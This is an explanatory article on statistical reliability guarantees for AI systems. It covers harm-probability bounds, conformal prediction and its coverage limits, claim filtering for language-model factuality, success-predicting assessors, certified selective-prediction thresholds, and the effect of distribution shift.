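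A lower bound on the probability of harm cannot prove that a model is safe. The bound of zero for Phi-4 means only that the search found nothing harmful at that setting, and a longer search could raise it. An upper bound would require adding up the probabilities of harmless replies and subtracting the total from 1. To show that harm has a probability of at most one in a million, the search would have to find harmless replies with a total probability of at least 99.9999%. This is difficult for long replies because each one is so unlikely. If the model gives each token in a 128-token reply a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about one in 700,000. The search also cannot count a reply as harmless from its beginning alone, because it can still become harmful later.

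The lower bound is also only as meaningful as the classifier. For the Wi-Fi question, Nazeri and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three software packages. One such reply warned that hacking into someone's Wi-Fi is illegal and then named Scapy, a common tool for working with network traffic. The bound is certain for replies that name these packages, but many people would not consider all of those replies harmful.

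## What does conformal prediction guarantee about a single input?

Conformal prediction replaces each of a system's answers with a set of candidates, whereas a bound on a failure rate leaves the answers unchanged. The developer chooses the coverage in advance, which is how often the sets should contain the correct answer, such as 90% of the time. The method then makes the sets just large enough to achieve that rate. The rate is an average across inputs, so the chance that the set for a particular input contains the correct answer can be much lower.

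### From scores to prediction sets

The most common version is split conformal prediction. If a is the share of misses the developer accepts, the method has four steps for a photograph classifier:

1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits a photograph badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives the label.
2. Calculate the score of the true label for each of the n calibration photographs.
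3. Sort these scores and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new photograph, return every label whose score is at most the threshold.

With n = 19 and a = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The set for a new photograph then contains every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.15. If it gives "cat" 0.55, "fox" 0.25 and "dog" 0.12, the set contains "cat" and "fox".

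The proof of coverage is a short argument about ranks. Add the score of the new photograph's true label to the 19 calibration scores. If the 20 photographs are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The set contains the true label exactly when that rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. In general,

P(the set contains the true label) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉ / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − a

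Ties can only raise this probability. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) notes that without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − a by at most 1/(n + 1), so the sets are not much more cautious than they need to be.

The formula uses n + 1 rather than n because the new photograph's score is ranked along with the calibration scores. With ten calibration photographs, using n would select the 9th smallest score and reduce coverage to 9/11, or 82%.

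The proof does not require the classifier to be accurate. Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* that low-quality scores lead to larger sets, which in the worst case contain every label. The method also has to return every label when the calibration set is too small, because the formula then gives a rank larger than the number of scores. The developer needs at least nine calibration cases for 90% coverage and at least 999 for 99.9%.

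### One calibration set, many users

The 90% in the proof is an average over the calibration set, the new photograph and its label. But a company usually calibrates once and applies the same threshold to every photograph. Its long-run coverage is then a fixed number, which may be above or below 90% depending on which calibration cases it drew.

For i.i.d. data without ties, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the standard deviation of this number as approximately

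√(a(1 − a) / (n + 2))

For n = 1,000 calibration cases and a = 0.1, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is 0.95 percentage points. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, because coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%. With 19 cases, the standard deviation is 6.5 points, and about one calibration set in twelve gives coverage below 80%.

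A developer can guard against an unlucky calibration set with a PAC bound. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) proves that, with the chosen confidence, coverage falls short of 1 − a by at most the margin from Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 calibration cases, a 90% target and 95% confidence, coverage is at least 86.1% by this bound and about 88% by an exact binomial calculation. To have 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%, the developer can use roughly the 916th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 901st.

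### An average that hides a badly served group

More calibration data reduces the effect of an unlucky sample, but it does not make coverage equal across inputs. Coverage can average 90% when it is 95% for nine tenths of users and 45% for the rest, whose prediction sets miss the correct answer more often than they include it.

Suppose a model predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and the score is the distance between the prediction and the actual change. Split conformal prediction then gives every patient an interval of the same width, which is wider than necessary for patients whose response is easy to predict and too narrow for the others. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that a doctor's intervals could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

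Average coverage still limits how many inputs can have very poor coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) derives the limit from Markov's inequality. If the average miss probability is at most a, then for any δ, at most a fraction δ of inputs can have a miss probability above a/δ. With a = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, at most a fifth of inputs have coverage below 50%. With δ = 0.1 the bound is useless because a/δ is 100%. Average coverage of 90% is therefore compatible with prediction sets that always miss the correct answer for a tenth of inputs, provided they always contain it for the rest.

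Colombo also proves a tighter bound for cases where coverage is known to vary little between inputs. On CIFAR-10, with a 95% target, the estimated variance of coverage was 0.007. If that estimate were exact, at least nine tenths of images would have coverage of 70% or more, whereas Markov's inequality guarantees only 50% coverage for the same share. But Colombo estimated the coverage at each image from about eight nearest neighbours, and the theorem requires a limit on the error of such estimates. A developer cannot establish that limit without assuming something about how coverage changes between images.

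### Why useful coverage at every input is impossible

A stronger guarantee would give 90% coverage at each input separately, whatever the distribution of the data. Vovk, adapting a lemma by Lei and Wasserman, proves that prediction sets with this guarantee must be nearly useless when every individual input has zero probability of recurring.

The argument works for any photograph and any label, such as a photograph of a cat and the label "teapot". It compares two possible worlds that differ only in a small region of photographs similar to this one. In the second world, every photograph in that region shows a teapot. The region is so small that the calibration set will almost certainly contain no photographs from it. The calibration data therefore look the same in both worlds, so the method includes "teapot" in the photograph's set equally often in both. In the second world "teapot" is the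 true label, so the guarantee requires the set to include it at least 90% of the time. The method therefore includes it that often in the first world too, where the photograph shows a cat.

The same holds for every other label, so with a thousand categories, the average set must contain at least 900 labels. A procedure that ignores the photograph and returns the full list 90% of the time also averages 900 labels, so no method with the stronger guarantee produces smaller sets on average. When the answer is a number rather than a label, the prediction interval is infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

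If the same input recurs, as with a form that has only a few possible answers, the developer can calibrate on earlier cases with that exact input. The two-worlds argument still applies in practice to digital photographs, because nearly all of them are too rare to appear in the calibration set, even though the number of possible photographs is finite. The developer can instead assume that similar inputs have similar label distributions. That assumption may well be reasonable, but the guarantee then depends on it.

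Barber and colleagues tried the weaker goal of covering every subgroup that makes up at least a certain share of the population, without naming the subgroups in advance. A simple method is to raise the overall coverage. With 99% coverage overall, every subgroup of at least 10% of patients gets at least 90% coverage, because even if all the misses fall in one such subgroup, its miss rate is at most 10%. However, this makes every patient's interval much wider. They prove that no method can do substantially better, because there are too many possible subgroups to protect. They make more progress by restricting the subgroups, for instance to patients who resemble one another.

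### Groups and shifts chosen in advance

Vovk's method can guarantee coverage within groups that the developer names beforehand, by calibrating each group separately. With one threshold for photographs taken by day and another for those taken at night, coverage is at least 90% in both groups. Groups can also depend on the true label. A spam filter can then have separate limits for genuine email and spam on how often its prediction sets miss the true label. This helps because losing a genuine message usually does more harm than letting spam through.

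Separate calibration requires enough labelled cases in each group, and no input can belong to two groups. Gibbs and colleagues allow groups to overlap. In their method, the threshold for an input is the sum of one adjustable number for each group it belongs to, so the threshold for a photograph of a rainy night is the "night" number plus the "rain" number. Quantile regression chooses these numbers by minimising a total penalty. For a 90% target, the penalty is 0.9 for each unit by which a calibration score exceeds its threshold, and 0.1 for each unit by which a score falls below. At the minimum, a small change to the "night" number cannot reduce the total, which means that about 90% of the night scores are below their thresholds. The regression is repeated for each candidate label, with the new photograph's score for that label included, so that exchangeability applies as in the simpler proof.

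Coverage is then at least 90% in every named group. If the scores vary continuously, the excess over 90% is at most

number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of inputs)

With five groups and 1,000 calibration cases, this is about five percentage points for a group that makes up a tenth of inputs. The guarantee for each group is still an average, so it can hold for night photographs and for rainy photographs while coverage is poor on rainy nights, unless the developer also lists rainy nights as a group.

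The same theorem covers some changes in the mix of inputs. If the share of night photographs rises from 20% to 60%, coverage stays at 90% or more because it is at least 90% for both day and night photographs. More generally, the developer can choose a family of shifts, such as ones that make older patients gradually more common. Coverage holds for every shift in the family, provided the family has a fixed number of parameters and the relationship between inputs and labels does not change. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this approach to groups and shifts that depend on inputs and labels together.

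The method of Gibbs and colleagues gives these stronger guarantees, but *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that it produced prediction sets significantly larger than optimal and needs extra computation for each new input.

### Sets of answers from a language model

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability, so split conformal prediction works as it does for photographs. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with a coverage target of 90%. Average coverage was 90.2% when the model ran with the same settings as during calibration, but it could fall well below the target when the settings changed. Coverage can also fall when the subject of the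 questions changes. To address this, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones.

An open question such as "Who was Michael Valpy?" has no short list of possible answers. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) therefore start with a single answer and remove claims until the rest are all correct with a stated probability. An answer with fewer claims is compatible with more possible truths, so removing claims has the same effect as enlarging a prediction set.

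They used GPT-4 to write an answer, split it into claims and give each claim a confidence score. The scoring method that worked best was to generate five more answers to the same question and count how many contained the claim. For each calibration answer, they checked the claims by hand and found the highest score of any false claim. Removing every claim with that score or lower leaves only true claims. They sorted these highest scores and took the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉ as the threshold. In a new answer, they kept only the claims that scored above the threshold. The proof uses the same argument about ranks as before, with the highest score of any false claim in place of the true label's score.

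The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − a, the shortened answer contains no false claim. A claim counts as correct if the reference material supports it, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the labels on the calibration answers. An answer also counts as correct if the method has removed every claim from it.

### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets. At most about 30% of GPT-4's short biographies were free of errors. The method raised this share to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. Removing about a quarter of the claims from answers to real search queries raised the share of correct answers by about 15 percentage points, and removing about a tenth had a similar effect on mathematics problems. Each calibration set had only 25 answers, and the measured share of correct answers varied by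 about nine percentage points between random splits.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 was asked about John Estes. It listed four people of that name, including a blues guitarist and an American football player, and said it could not tell which one the user meant. After filtering, only the guitarist remained. Every remaining claim may be true, but a user who wanted the football player would get a confident answer about someone else.

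*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the method to GPT-6 Luna and the older, smaller Llama 3.1 8B, after each model had searched Wikipedia for evidence. The questions came from three datasets: HotpotQA (questions that need several pieces of evidence), Natural Questions (real Google queries) and TriviaQA (trivia questions). The table gives the GPT-6 Luna results, averaged over 100 random splits of 60 questions per dataset.

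| Dataset | Target | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Remaining answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| | 90% | 80% | 62% | 89% |
| | 95% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| | 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| | 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| | 90% | 74% | 70% | 89% |
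| | 95% | 51% | 43% | 96% |

At the 95% target, 83% of the answers to Natural Questions were empty. The method could meet its target because empty answers counted as correct. Of the answers that still contained text, only 89% had every claim supported. The theorem doesn't guarantee 95% for these answers, which are the only ones a user would rely on.

The 95% results might be better with a larger calibration set. With 30 calibration answers, the rank is ⌈31 × 0.95⌉ = 30, so the threshold is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the set. One unsupported claim with a high score can therefore raise the threshold enough to remove every claim from most new answers. A few hundred calibration answers would make the threshold less sensitive to one claim.

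A better language model can keep less text after filtering. Before filtering, 85% of GPT-6 Luna's TriviaQA answers were fully supported, compared with 67% of Llama's. At the 95% target, however, some text survived in only 51% of GPT-6 Luna's answers, compared with 60% of Llama's. Each model judged its own claims, so the two models' figures are not strictly comparable. But the result fits the explanation in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) that the amount of surviving text depends on both how many claims are false and how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. Rehman and Yeh scored claims by their similarity to the passages the model had retrieved, and a claim can be very similar to a passage that contradicts it.

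Filtering claims one at a time also works poorly for reasoning, because the filter can remove a step that a later one depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. A method in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) may instead keep a few incorrect steps to avoid removing correct ones that later steps need.

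A method can also keep more text by giving a weaker guarantee. *IntroConformal* (2026), which covers models that describe images, limits the average share of false claims among those it keeps. One false claim in an answer with 20 claims then counts as a 5% error rather than a complete failure. This standard is sensible for a picture caption but less so for medical advice, where a single false claim about a dose could do serious harm.

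### A different probability for each answer

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) address both the lost text and the uneven coverage in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. They found that filtered biographies were substantially less likely to be correct when their subjects were probably rare in the model's training data, a difference that the average guarantee concealed.

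To keep more text, they trained a program to combine four confidence scores into a better one. On medical questions with a 90% target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%. Because most of the text was still removed, they also let the target vary by question. Their method chooses a target probability that should keep at least 70% of the claims, and reports it with the answer. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, a fixed 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept nearly all of it.

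Across the medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched the measured share of correct answers. The method also has a formal guarantee for groups that the developer names, such as areas of medicine. Among a group's answers with reported probabilities between 60% and 70%, for example, the share without a false claim equals, on average, the reported probability. A reader of the shingles answer therefore learns much more from its 63% than from a single figure for all questions, including that the answer has a considerable risk of error. But the 63% is still an average over the answers in its group and range, and some of those may be far more reliable than others.

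## How well can success on a given input be predicted, and can the prediction be certified?

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, A to F, with the same average score of 62.5% but different patterns of failure. A's results depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and B's on how foggy it is. Predicting C's or D's results requires knowing both. No simple formula based on fog and bends can predict when E or F will fail. If A fails on winding roads, its owner can drive those stretches and leave the rest to A, but F's owner doesn't know when to take over.

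An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether a system will succeed on a given input. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function a(x) that estimates P(v = 1 | x), where x is the features of the input and v is 1 if the system's output is valid and 0 if not. The assessor doesn't have to predict the output. A common measure of its error is the Brier score, the average of (a(x) − v)² over many inputs.

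*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines how unpredictable a system is by the best score that any predictor in a chosen family F can achieve:

unpredictability = min over a in F of E[(a(x) − v)²]

The result depends on the family F. If F contains only formulas with one variable, A is predictable but C is not. Some failures cannot be predicted by any predictor. If a system succeeds at random 70% of the time on the same input, the best possible prediction is a 0.7 probability of success, which has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

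Predictability is worth having only if the system also performs well, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Failures can also be hard to predict even when the system's behaviour is simple. If a classifier labels every photograph "cat", its output is easy to predict, but predicting when it will be wrong requires working out which photographs show cats, which is the task the classifier was meant to do.

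### Calibration and discrimination

An assessor is calibrated if its predictions match the observed success rates, so that the system succeeds on 80% of the inputs with a prediction of 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups similar predictions and averages the gap between predicted and actual success rates across groups. An assessor discriminates well if it gives higher predictions to successes than to failures. The AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

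Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Here are three assessors it could have:

| Predictions | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 60% for the 70 right answers, 50% for the 30 wrong ones | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 90% for 60 questions (54 right), 40% for the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

Suppose a system answers 70% of inputs correctly. An assessor that predicts a 70% chance of success for every input is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. A second assessor predicts 60% for some answers, all of them correct, and 50% for the rest. It is badly calibrated, yet a user who accepted only answers with predictions above 55% would never accept a wrong one.

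Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination. A developer can use labelled data to fit a function that converts each score into a realistic probability. But if higher scores always become higher probabilities, the order of the answers stays the same. Any group of answers selected by a threshold on the probabilities could also be selected by a threshold on the original scores, so the conversion cannot improve discrimination.

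### The model's own confidence

A language model's confidence can come from the probabilities it gives to its tokens, from the agreement between several of its answers, or from a number it states. Stated confidence needs only a text interface. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested it on eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions lead to wrong answers. They gave each answer a confidence score, which Shen converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

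The models' median confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets of questions, although their accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was closer to the high confidence that all the models expressed. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66. Gemma3-12B answered 89% of the ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence barely helped identify the 11% it got wrong.

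Shen also tried to repair the calibration. Temperature scaling, a popular method, divides the log-odds of each confidence score by a constant. This can lower a confidence of 95% towards 50% but never below it, so it cannot work for a model that is always more than 50% confident and usually wrong. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, which removes this limit. For Gemma3-1B, which answered a quarter of the ARC questions correctly, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.69 to 0.03. A user could then tell from the scores that the model was usually wrong, but its AUROC stayed at 0.52, so the scores were little better than chance at identifying which answers were correct.

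These results concern small models and one way of expressing confidence. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an older experiment in which four versions of GPT-3 reformatted data. The models' own confidence predicted success slightly better than an external assessor did, with Brier scores of 0.10 to 0.12 against 0.13 to 0.14. But later training on human preferences can make a model's confidence less reliable, and a model has to process a question before it can produce a confidence estimate.

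The external assessor in the GPT-3 experiment could reject questions before the model ran. Rejecting those with a predicted success rate below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 55% on all questions to 69% on those that remained.

### Reading the activations

Developers with access to a model's internals can also use its activations to predict whether it will succeed. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate their chance of answering a question correctly before proposing an answer. One version had an extra output layer that calculated the estimate from the activations. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the results as satisfactory, except that the models struggled with new kinds of task.

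Predicting success from a model's activations before it answers saves the computation needed to write an answer that the user will reject, but the model must still process the question. Customers who can only send text to a company's model can't use this approach. *PredictaBoard* accepts assessors that read activations, but its own baseline assessors use only the text of the question, so its results don't show whether activations or text give better predictions.

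### Predicting from what a question demands

An external assessor learns from earlier questions and whether the model answered them correctly. If it learns that certain words tend to go with failure, it may predict wrongly when the subject changes. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes each question by what answering it demands.

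GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to "5+" on 18 scales, for such things as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. It followed written instructions, and its ratings agreed well with those of human raters on a sample of 900. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(L−1) can answer a question at level L, so one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. A 19th number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

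The resulting collection, ADeLe, contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on it. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. One 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. Two of the benchmarks, GSM8K and OlymMATH, are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, but typical demands on those scales are 0 to 2 in GSM8K and around 4 or 5 in the hard part of OlymMATH. The model correctly answered 90.5% of the questions in GSM8K but only 13.3% in the hard part of OlymMATH.

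For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict success from the 19 numbers. The table gives averages over the 15 models:

| Test questions | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Questions from tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

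The assessor based on demands was compared with two assessors that use the text of the question. A fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters discriminated about as well on familiar tasks, but its calibration error was 0.04 and its AUROC fell to 0.79 on new tasks. The AUROC of a random forest that used the average meaning of the words fell to 0.74. On new benchmarks, both did much worse than the assessor based on demands. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, that assessor took about four seconds to train and test for each model, whereas the fine-tuned Llama model took around 300 hours on a graphics processor.

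Results for OpenAI's models show that a more accurate model isn't always more predictable. The accuracies come from the supplement by Zhou and colleagues, and the AUROC figures from a note by the ADeLe Team:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage-002 | 10% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| o1-mini | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
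| o1 | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. This figure appears to be the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. It means that about 88% of the time, the method would give a higher predicted chance of success to a question GPT-4o got right than to one it got wrong, which is different from predicting 88% of outcomes correctly.

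Part of the method's success may depend on how benchmarks are built. In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues found that an assessor could predict success fairly well from just three features: how unusual a question is, how much work it involves and how hard it is to guess. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a 25% chance of being right, but people who ask a chatbot for advice don't usually supply the options. Zhou and colleagues also removed about 12% of the questions because two AI graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. Questions from real users would include many such cases.

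All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that developers have since released much more powerful models and agents. The best of the 15 already succeeded often at level 5, where the collection had few questions. Most of these questions would be easy for a stronger model, so an assessor would have few failures to learn from. Microsoft mentions improved reasoning in GPT-5 but doesn't test how well the method predicts that model's successes. The AUROC figures are good evidence that demands are useful features, but a developer would need fresh results to know how well demands predict a current model's success.

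### How much can a system answer at a given error rate?

AUROC and calibration error don't directly measure how many questions a system can safely handle. *PredictaBoard* evaluates a model and its assessor together. For a given error tolerance, it finds the lowest threshold on the assessor's score at which the accepted answers meet the tolerance, and reports the share of questions above that threshold. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this share the predictably valid region.

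In the example with 100 questions, suppose the tolerance is 10%. With the assessor that always predicts 70%, the system must answer either every question or none, and since answering every question gives 30% errors, it can answer none. With the assessor that predicts 90% or 40%, it can answer 60 questions, of which six will be wrong. With the one that predicts 60% or 50%, it can answer 70 without an error, despite the poor calibration. If the tolerance is 5%, the system can no longer answer any questions with the second assessor, but it can still answer 70 with the third.

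Pacchiardi and colleagues paired 41 language models with 12 assessors each, training the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro and testing them on the rest. Most of the 492 model-assessor pairs did about as well as a trivial predictor, and the best had an AUROC of around 0.7. With a 20% error rate allowed, the leading pairs could answer a good share of the questions, but the best model was already right on 75% of them, so the assessor had little to do. The share fell sharply when the allowed error rate was 10%, and below 5% it was close to zero for every pair.

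The ranking of the pairs also depended on the tolerance, so a developer should choose the tolerance before comparing the pairs. When Pacchiardi and colleagues tested the same assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a different collection of tasks, the shares were lower and other pairs ranked highest.

The gap between these results and those for ADeLe is probably due largely to the questions. ADeLe mixes date arithmetic, on which GPT-4o was right 99% of the time, with Olympiad mathematics, on which it was right 34% of the time, so an assessor can discriminate well just by recognising the type of question. MMLU-Pro is more uniform. Even the simple assessor based on word meanings had an AUROC of 0.74 on ADeLe's new tasks, higher than nearly all the pairs in *PredictaBoard*. A company whose customers all ask similar questions should not expect figures as high as those for ADeLe.

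### From a prediction to a certificate

Selective prediction can provide a guarantee: the system answers only when its confidence score passes a threshold, and the developer calculates an upper bound on the error rate of those answers. A low error rate in a sample of accepted answers is not a guarantee by itself. Neither is an assessor's prediction that the system has a 95% chance of success on an input, even if the assessor was well calibrated in the past.

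If the threshold is fixed in advance, the developer collects labelled cases from the intended source and counts the errors among those that pass. The Clopper-Pearson formula gives an upper bound on the error rate for accepted answers. If 25 of 500 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 5% and the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 6.9%, so the threshold would meet a limit of 7% but not one of 5%.

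If the developer tries 20 thresholds and picks one afterwards, the union bound raises the 6.9% to about 8.4%.

Only accepted cases count towards the 500. If the threshold accepts half of all questions, the developer needs about 1,000 labelled cases. A stricter threshold accepts fewer cases, so it can lower the observed error rate and still give a worse bound. If it accepts only 50 cases and one is wrong, the observed error rate is 2%, but the upper bound for a threshold fixed in advance is 9.1%.

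The bound is valid however bad the confidence score is. But if the score contains no information, accepted answers are wrong as often as rejected ones, and the developer may find no threshold that meets the limit. The bound applies to the answers that users see, whereas the conformal filter for language models could meet its target by returning empty answers. It still limits only the average error rate, so answers that barely pass the threshold may be wrong much more often than the rest.

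### Which small models earned a threshold?

Shen applied this method to the eleven small models, with 200 calibration questions from each source. Every distinct confidence value was a candidate threshold, which gave about 20 candidates per model on average. With 95% confidence, the error rate among accepted answers had to be at most 20%. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set earned a threshold:

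| Model | Questions | Share answered | Errors among these | Errors if it answered everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% | 21.5% |

Stated confidence contributed little to the two ARC certificates, because both models would have stayed well below 20% errors without rejecting any questions. It mattered more on TruthfulQA. For example, Qwen2.5-14B answered a legal question about domestic violence incorrectly, with a stated confidence of 90%. Platt scaling converted this to 69.6%, just below the threshold of 70.2%, so the system passed the question to a person.

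No model had a threshold that could be certified at an error limit of 10%, partly because 200 calibration questions are too few. With 20 candidate thresholds, a model that answered all 200 could make at most eight errors (4%) and still be certified. Qwen2.5-14B's error rate on ARC was about 8%, so it would typically make 16. If its observed error rate stayed at 8.1%, nearly 2,000 calibration questions would be enough to certify the model at 10%. More data would not help a model whose error rate is above 10% at every threshold.

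A model can also fail to be certified even though its error rate is within the limit. Gemma3-12B got 10.8% of the ARC test questions wrong, slightly fewer than Qwen2.5-7B, but the method certified no threshold for it, even with a 20% error limit. With 20 candidate thresholds and all 200 calibration questions accepted, the method would allow 24 errors. Gemma3-12B would be expected to make about 22, so an unlucky calibration set could easily push it over that number.

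Shen found a fault in the TruthfulQA data that could have produced a worthless certificate. In the version Shen's software used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A model that always chose the first option would have made no errors and easily qualified for a threshold. After Shen shuffled the options, the same strategy was right 24.8% of the time.

### Moving a threshold to other questions

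Calibration questions take work to label, so a developer may want to reuse a threshold from another task. Shen tried this with five models, using thresholds chosen for a 20% limit on ARC to decide which TruthfulQA questions the models should answer. Only two of the models had certified thresholds on ARC.

| Model | Certificate on ARC? | Share of TruthfulQA answered | Errors among these |
|---|---|---|---|
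| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemma3-12B | No | 99.4% | 32.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | No | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | No | 14.4% | 50.6% |

All five exceeded 20%. The models were less accurate on TruthfulQA but about as confident as before, so four of the thresholds still accepted nearly everything. Gemma3-4B answered only one question in seven, and half of its answers were still wrong.

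Shen then recalibrated the confidence scores separately for each task with temperature scaling. Gemma3-12B's error rate fell to 20.9%, but it now answered only 35% of the questions. Llama3.1-8B's error rate stayed at about 50%, because its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and recalibration could not change that. Gemma3-4B no longer answered any questions.

With 200 labelled questions from TruthfulQA itself, Qwen2.5-14B qualified for the stricter threshold, which let it answer 43.6% of the questions. The other four models did not qualify for any threshold, so under a 20% limit the system would have to pass all their TruthfulQA questions to a person.

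## When do guarantees based on samples stop holding after deployment?

Failure-rate bounds and conformal prediction sets are both calculated from past cases and applied to future ones. Their guarantees require that later cases come from the same source and go through the same system, and that the labels or verdicts on the past cases are correct. Shen's thresholds for science questions exceeded their error limit on TruthfulQA because the questions had changed. A guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same.

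### How much can a change in the inputs cost?

The proof for conformal prediction relies on the new case's score being equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. If night photographs tend to get higher scores and become more common after calibration, high ranks become more likely and the prediction sets miss the true label more often.

The total variation distance limits the damage. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event:

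TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

If the developer calibrates or tests on cases from distribution P and users send cases from distribution Q, the probability that a prediction set misses the true label can rise by at most the total variation distance, TV(P, Q). The same bound applies to the probability that a classifier makes an error.

Suppose 20% of the calibration photographs show night scenes, 60% of the photographs users send do, and nothing else changes. The distance between the two distributions is 0.4, so coverage of 90% could fall to 50% at worst. If coverage is 95% for day scenes and 70% for night scenes, overall coverage falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 80%.

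Even a small distance between the test and deployment distributions can greatly increase the rate of rare failures. Suppose a system fails on one test request in a million, but after release one request in a thousand is of a new kind on which it always fails. The distance is about 0.001, and the failure rate is about 1,000 times higher than in testing.

Developers can seldom calculate this distance. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls estimating it impractical without formulas for both distributions. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove that the distance between the score distributions is enough. That distance can be much smaller, for example when the change affects only features that the model ignores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which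 compares only the probabilities that a score is at most a given number. In one example, the total variation bound allows a coverage loss of 200 percentage points, which guarantees nothing, while the new bound can still be used to guarantee 90% coverage. But calculating scores for new cases requires their true labels, and a developer who has enough of those can recalibrate instead.

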